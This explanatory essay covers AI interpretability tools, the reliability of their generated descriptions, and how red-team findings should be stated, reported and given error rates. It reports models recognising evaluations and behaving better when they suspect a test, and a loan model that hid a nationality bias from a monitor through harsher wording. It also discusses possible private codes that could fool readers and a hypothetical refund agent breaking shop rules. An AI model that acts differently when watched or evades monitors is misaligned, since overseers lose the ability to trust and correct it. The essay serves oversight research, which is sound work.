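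Human investigators or newer models might use the tools better than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and now fairly old model. The researchers also implanted the hidden behaviours deliberately, which may make them easier to find than flaws that arise by accident. Even so, the results of the two tests are reasonably consistent. Varied prompting was better for finding out what a model does, and the autoencoder helped most in explaining why it does it.

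### How often is the generated text wrong?

Anthropic's researchers checked the verbaliser's claims about the passage a model was reading, because these can be compared with the passage itself. According to a 2026 post, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of the Claude Opus 4.6 verbaliser's claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of those about specific details. False claims were usually related to the passage's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

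True claims were also more likely to recur at several tokens, so Anthropic's researchers look for repeated themes and give little weight to single details. This is reasonable, but repetition is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because the same tool produces all the text from similar neighbouring activations and can repeat the same mistake.

Later studies of open models suggest that the reconstruction score mostly reflects general themes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether a released tool's output could separate true descriptions of an activation from false ones. The true description scored higher than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than a version with one false claim in 60.2% of 35 comparisons, which could easily be chance given the standard error of 6.7 points.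 The judge in these tests was the tool's own reconstructor, which had the real activation to compare against, so a human reader would be in a worse position.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time. Only about 2% of the 1,517 claims made a noticeable difference to the reconstruction. The true proportion is probably higher, because the test missed most cases of a topic that the activation was known to contain. But the reconstruction survived paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which also suggests that it depends on the gist.

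The researchers behind *How robust are natural language autoencoders* went further and trained a tool on deliberately false summaries. Their comparison used Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old open model:

| Summaries used at the start | Variance explained | Plausible claims after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

Training does remove text that serves no purpose. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, it disappeared from the tool's output within 100 training steps. But false statements can survive if they carry information about the activation. Anthropic's tool for Claude Opus 4.6 was far more accurate than either of these tools, despite its lower variance explained of 0.61. An overseer therefore can't use variance explained to decide which of two tools is more accurate.

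The verbaliser and reconstructor might also develop a private code, in which the reconstructor interprets words differently from how people do. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on artificial data. But when Denamganaï had another model reword the text from a released tool, it made little difference, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same when they paraphrased their tools' text or translated it into French. The risk of private codes is a good reason to test new tools, but nobody has found such codes in the released ones.

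Researchers are already trying to reduce the false claims. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the source text from an activation, then have a separate model answer questions about that text. This improved recovery of the gist by up to 17.1 percentage points over the strongest existing method, and of details by up to 9.3. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* adds a fact-checking reward to training and reports more truthful text, although the check covers only exact matches and the experiment used one model.

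These fixes mainly help with claims that a reader could check against the original text. Denamganaï points out that an activation-reading tool can outperform someone reading the transcript only on questions the transcript doesn't settle. Those questions, such as whether the model meant to fool a grader, are the ones an overseer most wants answered, but nobody has verified answers to check the tool against. The accuracy figures above don't show how often the tool is right about a model's reasoning.

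Overseers outside the laboratory may never hear of these limits. *Interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable*, a critical post, praises the caution of Anthropic's technical paper but complains that the accompanying video mentioned no limitations. Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators will treat the generated text as testimony, or the absence of incriminating text as proof of innocence. The second mistake may be harder to notice, because a report with no findings contains no claim for the regulator to check.

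### Which decisions did internal evidence change?

Internal evidence most clearly changed where investigators looked for a cause. The verbaliser's text led them to the data behind the language switching, although the behaviour alone might have done so. In the tool-result case, internal evidence changed their diagnosis from possible deception to a cached answer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't describe a similar effect on the model's release. It reports some increases in misaligned behaviour but says none affected the deployment assessment.

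Testers also learned a lot about the model's ability to recognise tests without looking inside it. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. But when the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the earlier models. A safety committee could conclude from this alone that the model's silence didn't mean it had failed to recognise a test. The internal measure adds evidence about whether the model suspected a test during a particular task.

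Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests models for developers, declined to give a formal assessment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It based this decision on the model's own words, which referred to being evaluated so often that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments.

Internal methods have a clearer advantage when a committee wants to know how much a model's good behaviour depends on its suspecting a test. Anthropic suppressed representations of test awareness in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and repeated its behavioural tests. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, especially cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model, but remained less common than in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were tested without suppression. Testers can also make their scenarios more realistic, but they can't be sure that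 the model no longer suspects a test.

Compute also limits what internal evidence can reveal. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one over every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Investigators have to choose where to look, and in both the language-switching and tool-result cases they chose by following up odd behaviour. A developer with a limited budget should therefore usually start with broad behavioural testing, then use internal tools on the failures that testing can't explain.

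When those tools produce an explanation, a safety committee can ask what the model would do differently if the explanation were false. For the question about Dallas, the researchers swapped Texas for California inside the model, and it answered "Sacramento", which it would not have done if the explanation were false. Nobody has published such a test for the script with the false "No_macro_used" label, so the committee should act on the broken instruction and treat the motive as a hypothesis.

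## What is lost when internal findings are put into human words?

Even well-tested internal findings have to be explained to overseers in words, and familiar words can imply claims that nobody has tested. A researcher who names a feature "deception" may have shown only that it becomes active on certain passages, but readers will interpret the name using everything they know about deceivers. A familiar word can also leave out the part of a finding that English has no name for.

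### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and models need new shared words. Their first premise, which they assume rather than prove, is that models divide the world into concepts differently from people. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised top players with a move against the champion Lee Sedol. The move may have relied on a pattern for which those players had no concept. Even where a model's concept seems to match a human one, Hewitt et al. expect close inspection to reveal differences.

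The second premise is that researchers want to find human-like concepts in models and accept familiar names too easily. In 2017 OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A label such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would have reminded readers that what the unit tracks probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

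The third premise is that successful words carry an intermediate amount of detail and can be combined with other words, as in "houseboat". A complete record of a network's computations is exact, but nobody can use it. Saying that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, "doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is easy to understand but too broad to predict a move.

Hewitt and colleagues largely concede the objection that existing words are enough if the description is long enough, but reply that long descriptions are cumbersome. Their title is therefore stronger than their argument supports. The argument does support coining a name when investigators keep finding a pattern that takes a paragraph to describe, because otherwise somebody will replace the paragraph with a familiar but misleading word.

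### Teaching a model a new word

The method adds a word to a model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model's input. The training data are pairs of better and worse answers to prompts containing the word. Because the rest of the model stays fixed, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

Two of the three demonstrations teach the model a human concept. One new word made Gemma, an open model from Google, meet length requirements far more often, and another made its answers more varied. Without the second word, Gemma chose 5 and 7 so often when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9 that 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen target. Random guessing would reach 69% after ten guesses. The new word raised Gemma's chances substantially.

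The third demonstration conveys information from model to human, the direction an overseer needs. The researchers trained a word for "good" on answers that Gemma itself had scored highly. When the word was used to request "extremely good" answers, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" answers. A request for a "not good" tiramisu recipe produced a refusal. This showed people that Gemma gives refusals low scores, which they could also have learned by reading the scores.

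Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went on to ask a model what its new words meant. They then put its description into a prompt in place of the word and measured whether the behaviour returned. They tried this on seven concepts, including flattery, refusals and wrong answers:

| What the prompt contained | Average share of the intended change |
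|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| A longer English description drawn from the model's answers | 83% |
| The best of the model's one-word synonyms | 39% |

Some of the synonyms work only for machines. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies. An overseer would learn nothing from a report that a model "gave a lack answer".

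The substitution test therefore measures how a description affects a model, not what a person would understand from it. For the word trained on wrong answers, the long description scored 127%, more than the training examples. Its instructions included replying with random words or strings of characters. Gibberish counts as a wrong answer, but an overseer who read that description would look out for gibberish and could miss a fluent mistake.

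### Four grandmasters learn from AlphaZero

People can also learn a model's concept without having a word for it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four of the world's best chess players. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

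The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. They looked for concepts, represented as directions in its activations, that scored the chosen line either higher at every step or lower at every step. They then kept only the concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of them. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not explain them better than human games did.

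Each grandmaster solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts, without ever being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen immediately. The pawn move weakens Black's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work.

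This is decent evidence that experts can learn something new from a model's internals, but weaker evidence that they learned these particular concepts. No comparison group studied other AlphaZero games, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have become more inclined to look for counterintuitive moves, though they doubt this effect was large because top players already look for such moves.

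The researchers struggled to name the concepts they had taught. They describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would hardly help anyone find the move. When an AI failure is hard to describe, well-chosen examples may similarly teach an overseer more than a label would. But these pupils had spent their lives studying chess, and a safety committee with an hour for each case will probably learn less from examples.

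### Testing a translation by intervention

When a finding does go into words, causal abstraction offers a way to check the translation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set out the idea. Let L be the network and H the simpler account of it. A dictionary τ translates states of the network into the account's terms, and ω matches each change i inside the network with a change to the account. The account passes if, for every such change,

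τ(result of L after i) = result of H after ω(i)

In other words, changing the network and translating the result should give the same answer as making the matching change in the account.

Suppose an engineer thinks that a shop's AI agent checks whether an order is recent and whether the item is faulty, and pays a refund only if both are true. In network A, x is 5 for recent orders and 0 for old ones, and y is 3 for faulty items and 0 for sound ones. The network pays when x + y is more than 6.

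The engineer runs the network on an old order for a faulty item. The sum is 3, so the network refuses. The engineer then copies x = 5 from a run on a recent order. The sum becomes 8 and the network pays, as the explanation predicts for an order that counts as recent. The other combinations also match its predictions, so the explanation passes.

Network B computes the same x and y, but also computes a third number, z, directly from the order's details. This number is 1 if the order is recent and the item is faulty, and 0 otherwise. The network pays only when z is 1.

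| Old order, faulty item | Engineer's account | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Set "recent" to true (x = 5) | Pays | Pays | Refuses |

Both networks make the same decision on every real order, and anyone can read "recent" from x in either of them. But network B doesn't use x, so adjusting x wouldn't repair its refunds. Real models present a similar problem. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) cites work showing that finding where a language model carries a fact doesn't mean that editing that place will change the fact effectively.

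### Where the test stops

Real networks rarely keep a concept in one number. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, such as when the objects match within each pair. Researchers found the expected steps only after rotating the space of activations, that is, measuring along new directions that each combined many units.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if such translations can be arbitrarily complicated. Network B, for example, passes if "make the order recent" can stand for setting x to 5 and then correcting z to agree with x and y. But the engineer is then doing the calculation that the account attributes to the network. A pass therefore means little unless the report also states what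 kind of translation the researchers allowed. Most researchers allow only linear ones, such as rotations.

Geiger and colleagues accept even complicated translations as genuine in a minimal sense, because such translations let an investigator control the network, but they deny that all of them explain much. People usually want to know what a system will do on untried inputs or after more training, and a translation can give control without predicting either.

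Suppose the shop numbers its orders consecutively, so that in every test the recent orders also have high numbers. The number x in network A might then track the order number rather than the date, and "recent" and "high order number" would pass the same tests. If the shop later buys another firm whose new orders have low numbers, a deployment lead who was told "recent" will expect refunds that the agent refuses. Only tests on orders that fit one description but not the other can show which is right.

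Explanations that pass tests with simple translations seem to help with prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which locating the variables of such an explanation inside a model helped predict its behaviour on altered tasks, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency. If a network uses a general procedure and applies it to the new input, the old explanation should still hold.

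### "Believes", "intends" and "deceives"

Words for mental states, such as "believed", imply more untested predictions than most words do. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) argues that people understand AI systems through the concepts they use for other people, and guess at whatever an explanation leaves out. In the paper's example, debris on a self-driving car's camera makes it misread a 20 km/h sign as 50, so the car speeds up, hits a bump and crashes into a wall. "The car believed the limit was 50" is a fair description of its internal state, but an overseer who reads only that might order new software when the camera needs cleaning.

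Each word also leads a reader to expect something different:

| Word | What an overseer will expect | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Believes | The model will answer and act consistently across tasks | The same answer under different wordings, and actions that change when the internal state does |
| Intends | If one route fails, the model will try another | The behaviour shifts when the action no longer serves the supposed goal |
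| Deceives | The model knows the truth, and its other reports are suspect | It holds an accurate version, and what it tells people depends on what they already know |

Geiger and colleagues analyze "believes" using three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and the state must be capable of being wrong. In network B, x meets the first condition but fails the second.

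A prompt can also change what a model believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and found it very hard to convince it otherwise. Gemini's claim to be Qwen was false, but "lied" is probably the wrong word. In another test, Gemini played a secret service agent who assures the president that some documents are safe. It added stage directions such as "I snap to attention", which suggests that it was writing fiction.

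There is a practical case for saying that an AI agent "intends" something. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents that must sometimes choose between honesty and finishing a task, argues that inferring an agent's goal from the first half of its run makes the second half much easier to predict. The paper makes no claim about mental states as people have them. It also notes that an agent's chain of thought fluctuates so much that it is often hard to say whether the agent acted intentionally.

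The word "deceives" requires the most evidence. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), an agent deceives only if it misleads someone while privately holding an accurate view of the facts. Smith and colleagues add that the agent must act because of the effect on the other party's mind, as a poker player does when bluffing. An opossum that plays dead also fools predators, but by reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum than the poker player.

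A loan-assessment model they discuss is harder to classify. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may just have acquired a habit. A deployment lead should withdraw it in either case. A safety committee deciding whether to trust the model's reports about its own work needs to know which happened, because a habit of harsh wording is little evidence about whether those reports can be trusted.

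Experiments can sometimes distinguish deception from behaviour that only looks deceptive. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested two families of open models on guessing games and simulated stock trading. Some behaviour that looked deceptive arose without the proposed mechanism. In other tests, changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for a deceptive answer, which is the kind of evidence needed to call behaviour deceptive.

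*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes how philosophers have considered loosening definitions so that a system can count as lying without having beliefs. The alternative is to look for states in the model that function as beliefs and intentions. The looser definitions are risky in failure reports because most readers will keep using the ordinary ones.

### Do human categories distort the findings?

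Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, think the problem is more than poor wording. They borrow the idea of an inscription error, in which people impose their own categories on a system and then mistake them for discoveries. Their main example is Anthropic's attribution graphs, including the one for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic's researchers sorted features by hand into groups such as "capital" and "Texas", so on this view much of the order in the graph came from them. The method produced interpretable graphs for only about 35% of prompts.

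They also argue that understanding a system comes from being able to act on it and see a dependable result. In an imagined clinic, a simple score adds 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a sign of heart damage) and half a point for being over 65. Patients with at least 2 points see a cardiologist the same day. A nurse can see that a patient with 1.5 points will qualify if the troponin test comes back raised. When the clinic switches to a chatbot, a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed, and it answers that this depends on the overall picture. The chatbot gives fluent reasons, but the staff can't check them against anything.

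The criticism is a fair warning about names, and about explanations given to people who can't test them. It is less convincing against findings supported by an intervention, such as the "Texas" group, which the researchers swapped for "California". Although the researchers decided where to draw the group's boundary, they could not dictate the result of the swap. Pafla and colleagues accept that such methods can be valuable for auditing and debugging.

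A description can also be partly wrong or incomplete and still lead to the right decision. For example, the internal state that researchers read as suspicion of a test may track only how artificial a prompt looks. If that state makes the model behave better, a safety committee should discount the good result under either description. But an engineer who wants to remove the effect by retraining needs to know which description is right. Training on more natural prompts might fix a reaction to artificial ones, but a model that recognises tests could go on recognising them from other clues.

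## How should a red-team finding be stated?

A red team can state a finding as an instance, a failure condition, a rate or a suspected cause. Overseers can act on any of these, but in different ways, so a report that confuses one with another can lead them to the wrong action.

Suppose testers run 200 simulated conversations in which a customer asks a shop's AI agent for a refund that the shop's rules forbid. In 40 of them, the order is 31 to 60 days old, past the shop's 30-day limit. In the other 160, the customer has used the item or bought it in a final sale. The agent pays 7 of the 200 refunds.

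| Statement | Example | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | The agent refunded a $90 kettle bought 45 days earlier. | Correcting that case and adding it to future tests |
| Failure condition | The agent sometimes refunds orders that are past the limit. | Restricting a use, such as by requiring approval for late returns |
| Rate | The agent paid 7 of 200 forbidden refunds. | Deciding which failures to deal with first |
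| Suspected cause | The agent follows an expired policy that allowed 60 days. | Repairing the system, once a test supports the suspicion |

Correcting a single case does little to prevent similar failures. If an engineer tells the agent never to refund that kettle, the agent can still give the next customer an improper refund on a toaster.

### How findings mislead

A single transcript can make a failure look common. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a testing platform that records, for each finding, a severity level, a score from 0 to 1, the most successful prompt with the system's reply, and a link to the full conversation. The score measures how completely the system complied in that exchange, but a deployment lead who sees 0.9 could easily mistake it for a 90% failure rate. The listed fields don't include the number of attempts, so a success after three attempts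 could produce the same record as one after 3,000.

An overall rate can also hide the conditions under which a system fails. All 7 of the shop's failures were among the 40 late returns, so the rate was 17.5% there and zero elsewhere. A deployment lead who sees only the overall 3.5% might accept the risk, or suspend all automatic refunds when restricting late returns would have been enough. *MERCI Cards* (2026) reports a similar problem with an AI system that averaged 0.92 across several measures of quality but would have failed a minimum score of 0.80 on two of them. The paper recommends setting such minimums before the results arrive, so that nobody can choose a threshold to fit them.

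The testers also need to check the failure condition. If the age of the order made no difference, the probability of all 7 failures falling among the 40 late returns would be less than 1 in 100,000. So chance is unlikely to explain this, but something that accompanies lateness, such as complaining twice, might. To find out, the testers need new conversations in which some late customers complain once and some punctual customers complain twice.

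Suspected causes are the easiest to overstate. Suppose the logs show that the agent retrieved the expired policy in all 7 failures. An engineer then checks the 33 late returns that the agent handled correctly and finds the same policy in 12 of them, so the evidence is less conclusive than it first looked. The agent retrieved the policy in 19 of 40 conversations and, if the suspicion is right, followed it in 7 of those 19.

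*Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) recommends reporting two such figures separately for coding assistants: how often the assistant reaches the harmful material, and how often it then acts on it. Either step can produce the same overall failure rate, but the defences differ. The shop could delete the expired policy or instruct the agent to check the date on any policy it reads. Until someone tries one of these changes and reruns the conversations, the report should describe the cause as suspected.

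### Seven failures in 200 trials

The observed failure rate is 7/200, or 3.5%, but another 200 conversations would probably give a somewhat different figure. The report should therefore include a range. A good choice for pass-or-fail results is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.035 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 1.7% to 7.0%. The true rate could plausibly be half the observed one or twice it. If testers repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

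Many evaluators use a simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 1.0% to 6.0% here. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that such intervals are too narrow for small tests. With 100 trials, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When testers find no failures in 200 trials, the simpler formula gives a range of 0% to 0%, as if they had proved the agent safe. The Wilson interval extends to 1.9%, or about one failure in every 53 conversations.

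Both formulas assume the trials are independent. If the testers wrote 10 customer scripts and ran each 20 times, they would learn much less about customers in general than from running 200 different scripts once each. A report should therefore give the number of scripts as well as the number of runs. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for clustered trials like these also works badly in small tests, and they prefer a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own rate.

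Scoring is another source of error, because testers often have a language model judge which conversations failed, and the judge can be wrong. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends estimating the judge's bias from a sample that people have also scored. Suppose a person reads 50 of the 200 conversations, chosen at random, and finds one failure that the judge missed and no false alarms. In that sample, the judge's failure rate was too low by 1/50, or 2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 3.5% + 2% = 5.5%. The range around this estimate is wider than the Wilson interval, because one missed failure in 50 conversations gives only a rough estimate of how many the judge missed in all 200.

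This correction is still necessary when the judge's agreement with people is high. Arawjo gives an example in which a judge with "substantial agreement" would have led a researcher to publish a false result. Few researchers get as far as this problem, since a survey cited in the paper found that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

Even a correctly calculated rate holds only for the situations sampled. Late returns made up 20% of the shop's tests. If they make up 5% of the forbidden requests from real customers, and the agent handles the others correctly, the overall failure rate will be about 0.9%. If they make up half after Christmas, it will be about 8.8%, outside the interval. The rate for late returns alone is more useful to the deployment lead, who can combine it with the shop's sales records. That rate still holds only if the simulated customers behave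 like real ones.

Small details of the test can matter as much as the mix of cases. In the coding-assistant tests, the measured failure rate fell from 25.7% to 10.2% when the assistant's working files included a security policy. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* recommends publishing the rates with and without such cues. A reader who sees only the lower rate can't tell whether the assistant is fairly safe or was responding to a hint.

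The testers' instructions also matter. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* found that they mattered about as much as the choice of model. The shop's testers used only requests that the rules forbid, so they did not learn whether the agent refuses refunds that customers are owed.

### What the reporting forms require

Outside researchers who find a flaw in an AI system usually have to describe it on a form. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 forms and proposals from AI companies, security agencies and incident databases in *FLARE-AI* (2026). One of OpenAI's forms has 7 fields, 4 of them compulsory. The form from MITRE, a US research organisation, has 53 fields, 15 of them compulsory.

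In a consultation with 49 experts, people who report flaws wanted short forms, while those who receive the reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem and judge its urgency. Developers, for example, wanted to know the model's version and whether the reporter had used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

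The researchers' own form, FLARE-AI, accepts any kind of flaw, whether or not it has caused harm. It builds on a 2025 proposal, with the same lead author, for third-party flaw reports. Its six required fields cover the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the impact and the time. The flaw's prevalence, its cause and the steps to reproduce it are optional.

Other formats serve different purposes. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) lists evidence that security testers should record when they test an AI system. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist for the evaluation results that developers publish with new models. So far, it covers only chemical and biological benchmarks.

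| Format | Instance | Failure condition | Rate | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues: flaw reports | Description required, supporting evidence optional | Steps to reproduce, optional | Prevalence, optional | Optional |
| *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*: platform records | Prompt and reply | Testing strategy | Not listed | Not listed |
| *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*: security tests | The behaviour and the objective it violated | Test conditions, settings, retrieved documents and permissions | Success frequency and variation between runs | Not listed |
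| McCaslin and colleagues: model evaluations | An example question and response | Model version and active safeguards | Scores, uncertainty and number of runs | Not listed |

FLARE-AI is probably right to leave the cause optional. Several of the academics consulted doubted that reporters could know whether a flaw came from the training data, human feedback or hidden instructions, especially in a closed system. There is less reason to leave out the rate. A sample FLARE-AI report gives the prevalence as "uncommon", which one reader may take to mean 1% and another 20%. A tester could enter the number of failures and the number of attempts in a few seconds. A user who met the failure once by accident could leave the number of attempts blank.

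McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to state what results would have changed their conclusions and to report notable disagreements about how to interpret the results. Both would help a safety committee distinguish a well-supported conclusion from a convenient one. McCaslin and colleagues found little consistency in what developers disclose in system cards, the reports published with new models. For example, Anthropic's 2026 account of language switching in Claude Opus 4.6 includes a transcript, a loose failure condition and a cause, but not how often the switching occurred.

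Published results often lack much more basic information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record omitted at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Where both a developer and an outside party had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers supplied none of these settings, and the outside parties supplied 16.6% of them on average. The missing settings make disagreements hard to resolve. In 52% of 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, the results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold.

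### One finding for three readers

The shop's testers could write their finding for the engineer like this:

> In 7 of 200 simulated conversations, the agent (version 3.2) paid a refund that the rules forbid. All 7 were among the 40 requests for orders 31 to 60 days old. The agent had retrieved the expired 60-day returns policy in all 7, and in 12 of the 33 late requests that it handled correctly. We suspect that it sometimes follows the expired policy, but have not tested this. Removing the policy and running the 40 conversations again, ten times each, would test it. Transcripts and retrieval logs are attached.

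This version leaves out how much harm the failure does and how often it is likely to happen with real customers, so an engineer with several other faults to fix couldn't tell which to fix first.

The deployment lead needs those facts and can do without the logs:

> The refund agent sometimes pays refunds on orders past the 30-day limit. It did so in 7 of 40 tests (17.5%, 95% interval 8.7% to 32.0%). It paid none in 160 tests of refunds that the rules forbid for other reasons. We get about 150 late requests a month, so we expect around 26 improper refunds a month (plausibly 13 to 48), at about $90 each. Requiring staff approval for late returns would prevent them while engineers look for the cause. We tested no orders older than 60 days.

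The suspected cause is missing, which doesn't affect the decision about approvals but could matter elsewhere. If the shop has another AI agent that answers questions about returns from the same documents, that agent may be quoting the expired policy to customers, and the deployment lead has no reason to check.

A version for a consumer regulator might be shorter:

> In tests with simulated customers, our AI agent paid some refunds that our rules do not allow. We know of no customer who lost money. Late returns now need staff approval. We have informed the agent's supplier, which serves about 60 other shops. We did not test whether the agent refuses refunds that customers are legally owed.

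The regulator's version leaves out the rate, the evidence and the suspected cause. Its last sentence may be the most important, because without it the regulator could mistake "no customer who lost money" for a test result. Leaving out the cause is a defect, though, because the cause affects whether the other 60 shops are at risk. They may have nothing to worry about if this shop simply forgot to delete an old file, but any of them could have the same problem if the agent tends to ignore the dates on documents. The shop should add a sentence stating both possibilities and when it expects to know which is right.

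Separate versions can also become inconsistent when people correct one and forget the others. Reuel and colleagues avoid this by generating two views from a single record. Researchers see which settings are missing, while policymakers see a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The policymaker summary also states what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. Feedback in interviews was generally positive, but the team has yet to test systematically whether people interpret results better with it.

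A shared record would also make it easier to send a finding to everyone affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that use tags to decide which organisations receive a report, much as software security centres do. A tag for the supplier's agent could alert the other 60 shops. Each shop would need to know the failure condition to check its own system.

### Can people work out the failure condition from examples?

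Someone has to generalize from individual failures to a failure condition, and people are not especially good at it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), using an image-recognition model that sometimes failed to spot objects such as trains, giraffes and broccoli. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 images and asked them to describe, for each group, the kind of image on which the model did badly. Some groups came from Domino or PlaneSpot, two algorithms designed to find related failures, and the rest were random samples of the model's errors.

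The researchers then looked for other images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |
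| All | 51% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Students found the algorithms' groups easier to describe than random errors, but descriptions that fitted more of the images were no more likely to be correct. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct only 60% of the time. For 75% of the algorithms' groups, at least one of the three students who saw the group described it differently from the others.

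The likely reason is that the algorithms select for errors. A group might contain many failures on snowy scenes even though the model handles most snowy scenes well. Red-team reports have the same bias, since testers save the transcripts of failures. Ten failures that all involve angry customers don't show that anger matters unless someone has also counted the angry customers the agent handled correctly.

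### Does a correct description help?

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave people descriptions of an AI's behavior that were correct by design. They divided 225 online workers among three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Within each task, a third had no AI, a third saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the same answers with warnings about where the AI did badly. For example, workers might be told that the AI was right only 20% of the time on reviews with more than three exclamation marks.

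Each participant classified 30 items. The AI's answers were scripted to be right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, 2 of the 5 items in one difficult group and 1 of the 5 in another. Warnings appeared only on the difficult items.

| Task | AI with warnings, compared with no AI | AI with warnings, compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Significantly more accurate | No significant difference |
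| Satellite images | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Birds | Significantly more accurate | No significant difference |

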